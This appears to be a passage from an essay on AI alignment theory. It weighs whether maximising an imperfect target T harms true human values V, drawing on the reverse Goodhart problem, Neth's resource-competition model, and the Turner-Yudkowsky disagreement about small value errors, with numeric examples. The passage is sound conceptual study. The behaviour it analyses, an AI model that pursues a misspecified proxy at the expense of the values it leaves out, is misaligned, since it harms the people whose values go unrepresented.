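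The fact that T is imperfect is not enough to show that a very high T usually reflects a mistake. *The reverse Goodhart problem* shows why. For any true value V, we can define V′ = 2T − V, so that wherever T overestimates V, it underestimates V′ by the same amount. If V and T − V are independent standard normals, a plan with T = 4 is worth 2 on average according to V, but 6 according to V′. Someone whose true values were V′ would therefore tend to get a better result from maximising T than T predicted.

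So the argument has to assume something about how human values relate to the target. Independence between V and the error is enough to produce disappointment, but the harm is limited unless the tails are unfavourable. Neth's model gives a more concrete reason to expect harm, because the things the target leaves out compete for resources with the things it includes. Whether real targets will leave out something important depends on how AI is developed.

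The claim that future agents will look for the plan with the highest score is also an assumption about how developers will build and train them. Turner's argument gives developers a reason not to build such agents and reflective agents a reason not to plan that way, but it doesn't show that training will produce the kind of agent he prefers.

Turner and Yudkowsky also disagree about what a small mistake in an agent's values would do, and Neth's example can illustrate both views. An agent that gives beauty half the correct weight reaches a world worth 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. Turner's two diamond lovers resemble this agent. If the agent leaves beauty out entirely, it reaches a world worth only 4.25, and Yudkowsky's heroin example resembles this case.
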